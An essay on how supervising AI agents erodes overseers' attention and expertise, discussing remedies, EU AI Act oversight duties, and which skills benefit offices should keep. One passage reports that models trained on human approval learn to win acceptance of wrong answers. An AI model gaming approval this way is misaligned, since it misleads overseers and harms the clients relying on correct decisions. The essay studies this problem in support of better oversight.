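Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an AI agent has to approve one step after another, and the agent produces plans and reports faster than anyone can read them, so she starts approving without looking closely. She also does less of the underlying work, so she becomes less able to judge what she approves.

People may fail to check AI well because they are tired or because they have lost the knowledge to judge its work. A break or a change of task will probably fix tiredness, but regaining lost knowledge takes months of practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both, including shifts, limits on how long people review, and regular work without AI. If an organisation adopted only the cheaper remedies, shifts and time limits, its reviewers would be more alert but would still lack knowledge they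 need, such as the exception for disabled clients.

They also describe how worn-out reviewers could make the AI worse. If a company treats approvals as evidence of success and trains its agents on them, the agents learn whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. This loop is hypothetical, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human approval made models better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

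Several of the remedies concern how the reviewer's job is set up. The person who approves the work should not benefit from approving it, and her employer should not judge her by how many items she gets through. These remedies seem especially worthwhile because they don't depend on her noticing that her judgement has slipped. Planted errors and compulsory breaks don't depend on that either.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their argument is reasonable, but some of their evidence for lasting harm is weak. For example, they cite brain recordings of essay writers, and other researchers have heavily criticised the analysis of those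 recordings.

A second objection is that better explanations and records of the AI's reasoning will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that to use an explanation, a person needs the abilities she is losing. Better tools avoid this only when they give her something she can check without those abilities, such as a page of the manual.

Some people expect well-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that safety frameworks and laws now require oversight, but that doesn't show that oversight does any good. A better reply is that developers often train AI on people's preferences, so if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers, the training can't be relied on to correct for that preference.

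### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

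Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under that proposal, they would apply to systems such as those that decide on benefits by December 2027 at the latest.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not say how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without it. The rule for reactor operators, by contrast, specifies a number of shifts they must work. A European benefits office could appoint a veteran as overseer and leave her in the post for ten years while the system handled every claim. If she lost her competence, the office would no longer meet the requirements of Article 26, but nothing in these two articles would require anyone to check.

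### The case for letting skills go

Practice takes time from other work. If a caseworker handles thirty claims a week, works six of them by hand and needs an extra half hour for each, she spends three more hours on them, or 7.5% of a forty-hour week. In an office with a backlog, this would make some clients wait longer for their money.

Using invented inputs, Gan and Gan model the cost of requiring that an organisation always be able to catch half of all errors when its automated checker fails. With a weak or middling checker, the requirement adds no cost, because the staff are already good enough to meet it. With a strong checker, it adds about 15% to the combined cost of upkeep and errors.

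Organisations may have less expensive ways to manage. In the model, the organisation with the strong checker catches 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. If it accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work, up from 5%, it catches 50.6% without training anybody. A benefits office could do this by sending more refusals for a second look. An organisation can also postpone decisions, pause the service or bring in outside experts. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few skilled people of its own, or none, where one of these options is safe and quick enough.

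Practice can also put other people at risk. The FAA says that automatic flight systems have made flying safer, so an airline has good reason to prefer that its pilots use them on ordinary flights. Flying by hand with passengers aboard builds skill for later but makes the current flight a little less safe. Simulators let pilots practise without that risk. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, according to research that Gan and Gan cite. The office could similarly have caseworkers practise on old claims, where mistakes hurt nobody.

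Many employers are instead pushing their staff to use AI more. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told his staff that he now expected everyone to use AI, and that the company would ask about it in performance reviews. An employee who spends an afternoon working without AI could seem not to be trying. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop targets that discourage scrutiny. That is a smaller sacrifice than deliberately making AI worse to encourage people to learn, but managers would have to accept lower output figures.

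Some skills also aren't worth keeping. Most adults are probably worse at mental arithmetic than shopkeepers were before electronic tills, but hardly anybody suffers for it, because calculators are nearly always right. People who leave arithmetic to a calculator can spend the time on something that matters more to them. Nobody could keep every skill that machines have taken over, and anyone who tried would have little time to learn new ones.

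### Choosing which skills to keep

Which skills to maintain depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, whether people without the expertise could find it, and how long each skill takes to relearn.

The harm from an error grows with the number of people it affects. A caseworker's mistake in adding up one client's income loses money for that client alone, but if she accepts the false rule about medical costs, every disabled client under sixty she advises could lose money until somebody corrects her.

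Most people don't need to keep a skill if an outsider can reliably check the results. Caseworkers can forget how to calculate a benefit by hand as long as the calculator works and somebody knows enough to update it when the rules change.

The time it takes to relearn a skill matters only once someone has noticed a problem, and that may never happen if the assistant's errors are hard to spot. So a skill that people can relearn in a week is a good one to let lapse if they use it to produce answers, but a poor one if they need it to recognise wrong answers.

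The relearning times in this table are rough guesses.

| Skill | Harm from an undetected error | Can people check without expertise? | Time to relearn | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Usually small | Yes, with a calculator | Weeks | Let it go |
| Calculating a benefit by hand | One client loses money | Yes, with the agency's calculator | Days | Keep it in the people who maintain the calculator |
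| Knowing the exceptions to the medical deduction | Many clients lose money, perhaps for years | Only if something points to the exception | Months | Keep it in those who approve refusals |
| Flying when the airspeed readings are false | Possibly hundreds of deaths | No, and there is no time to ask | Several simulator sessions | Keep it in every pilot |

The third row is the expensive one, but not every caseworker needs to know every exception. The office could give each person one area, such as medical costs or back pay, in which she works some claims by hand, marks the tests and reviews the refusals the assistant has explained. If a newcomer takes six months to learn an area, the office needs at least two people in each. Otherwise, when the only one resigns, nobody will be left to train her replacement or to check that part of the assistant's work for the next six months.
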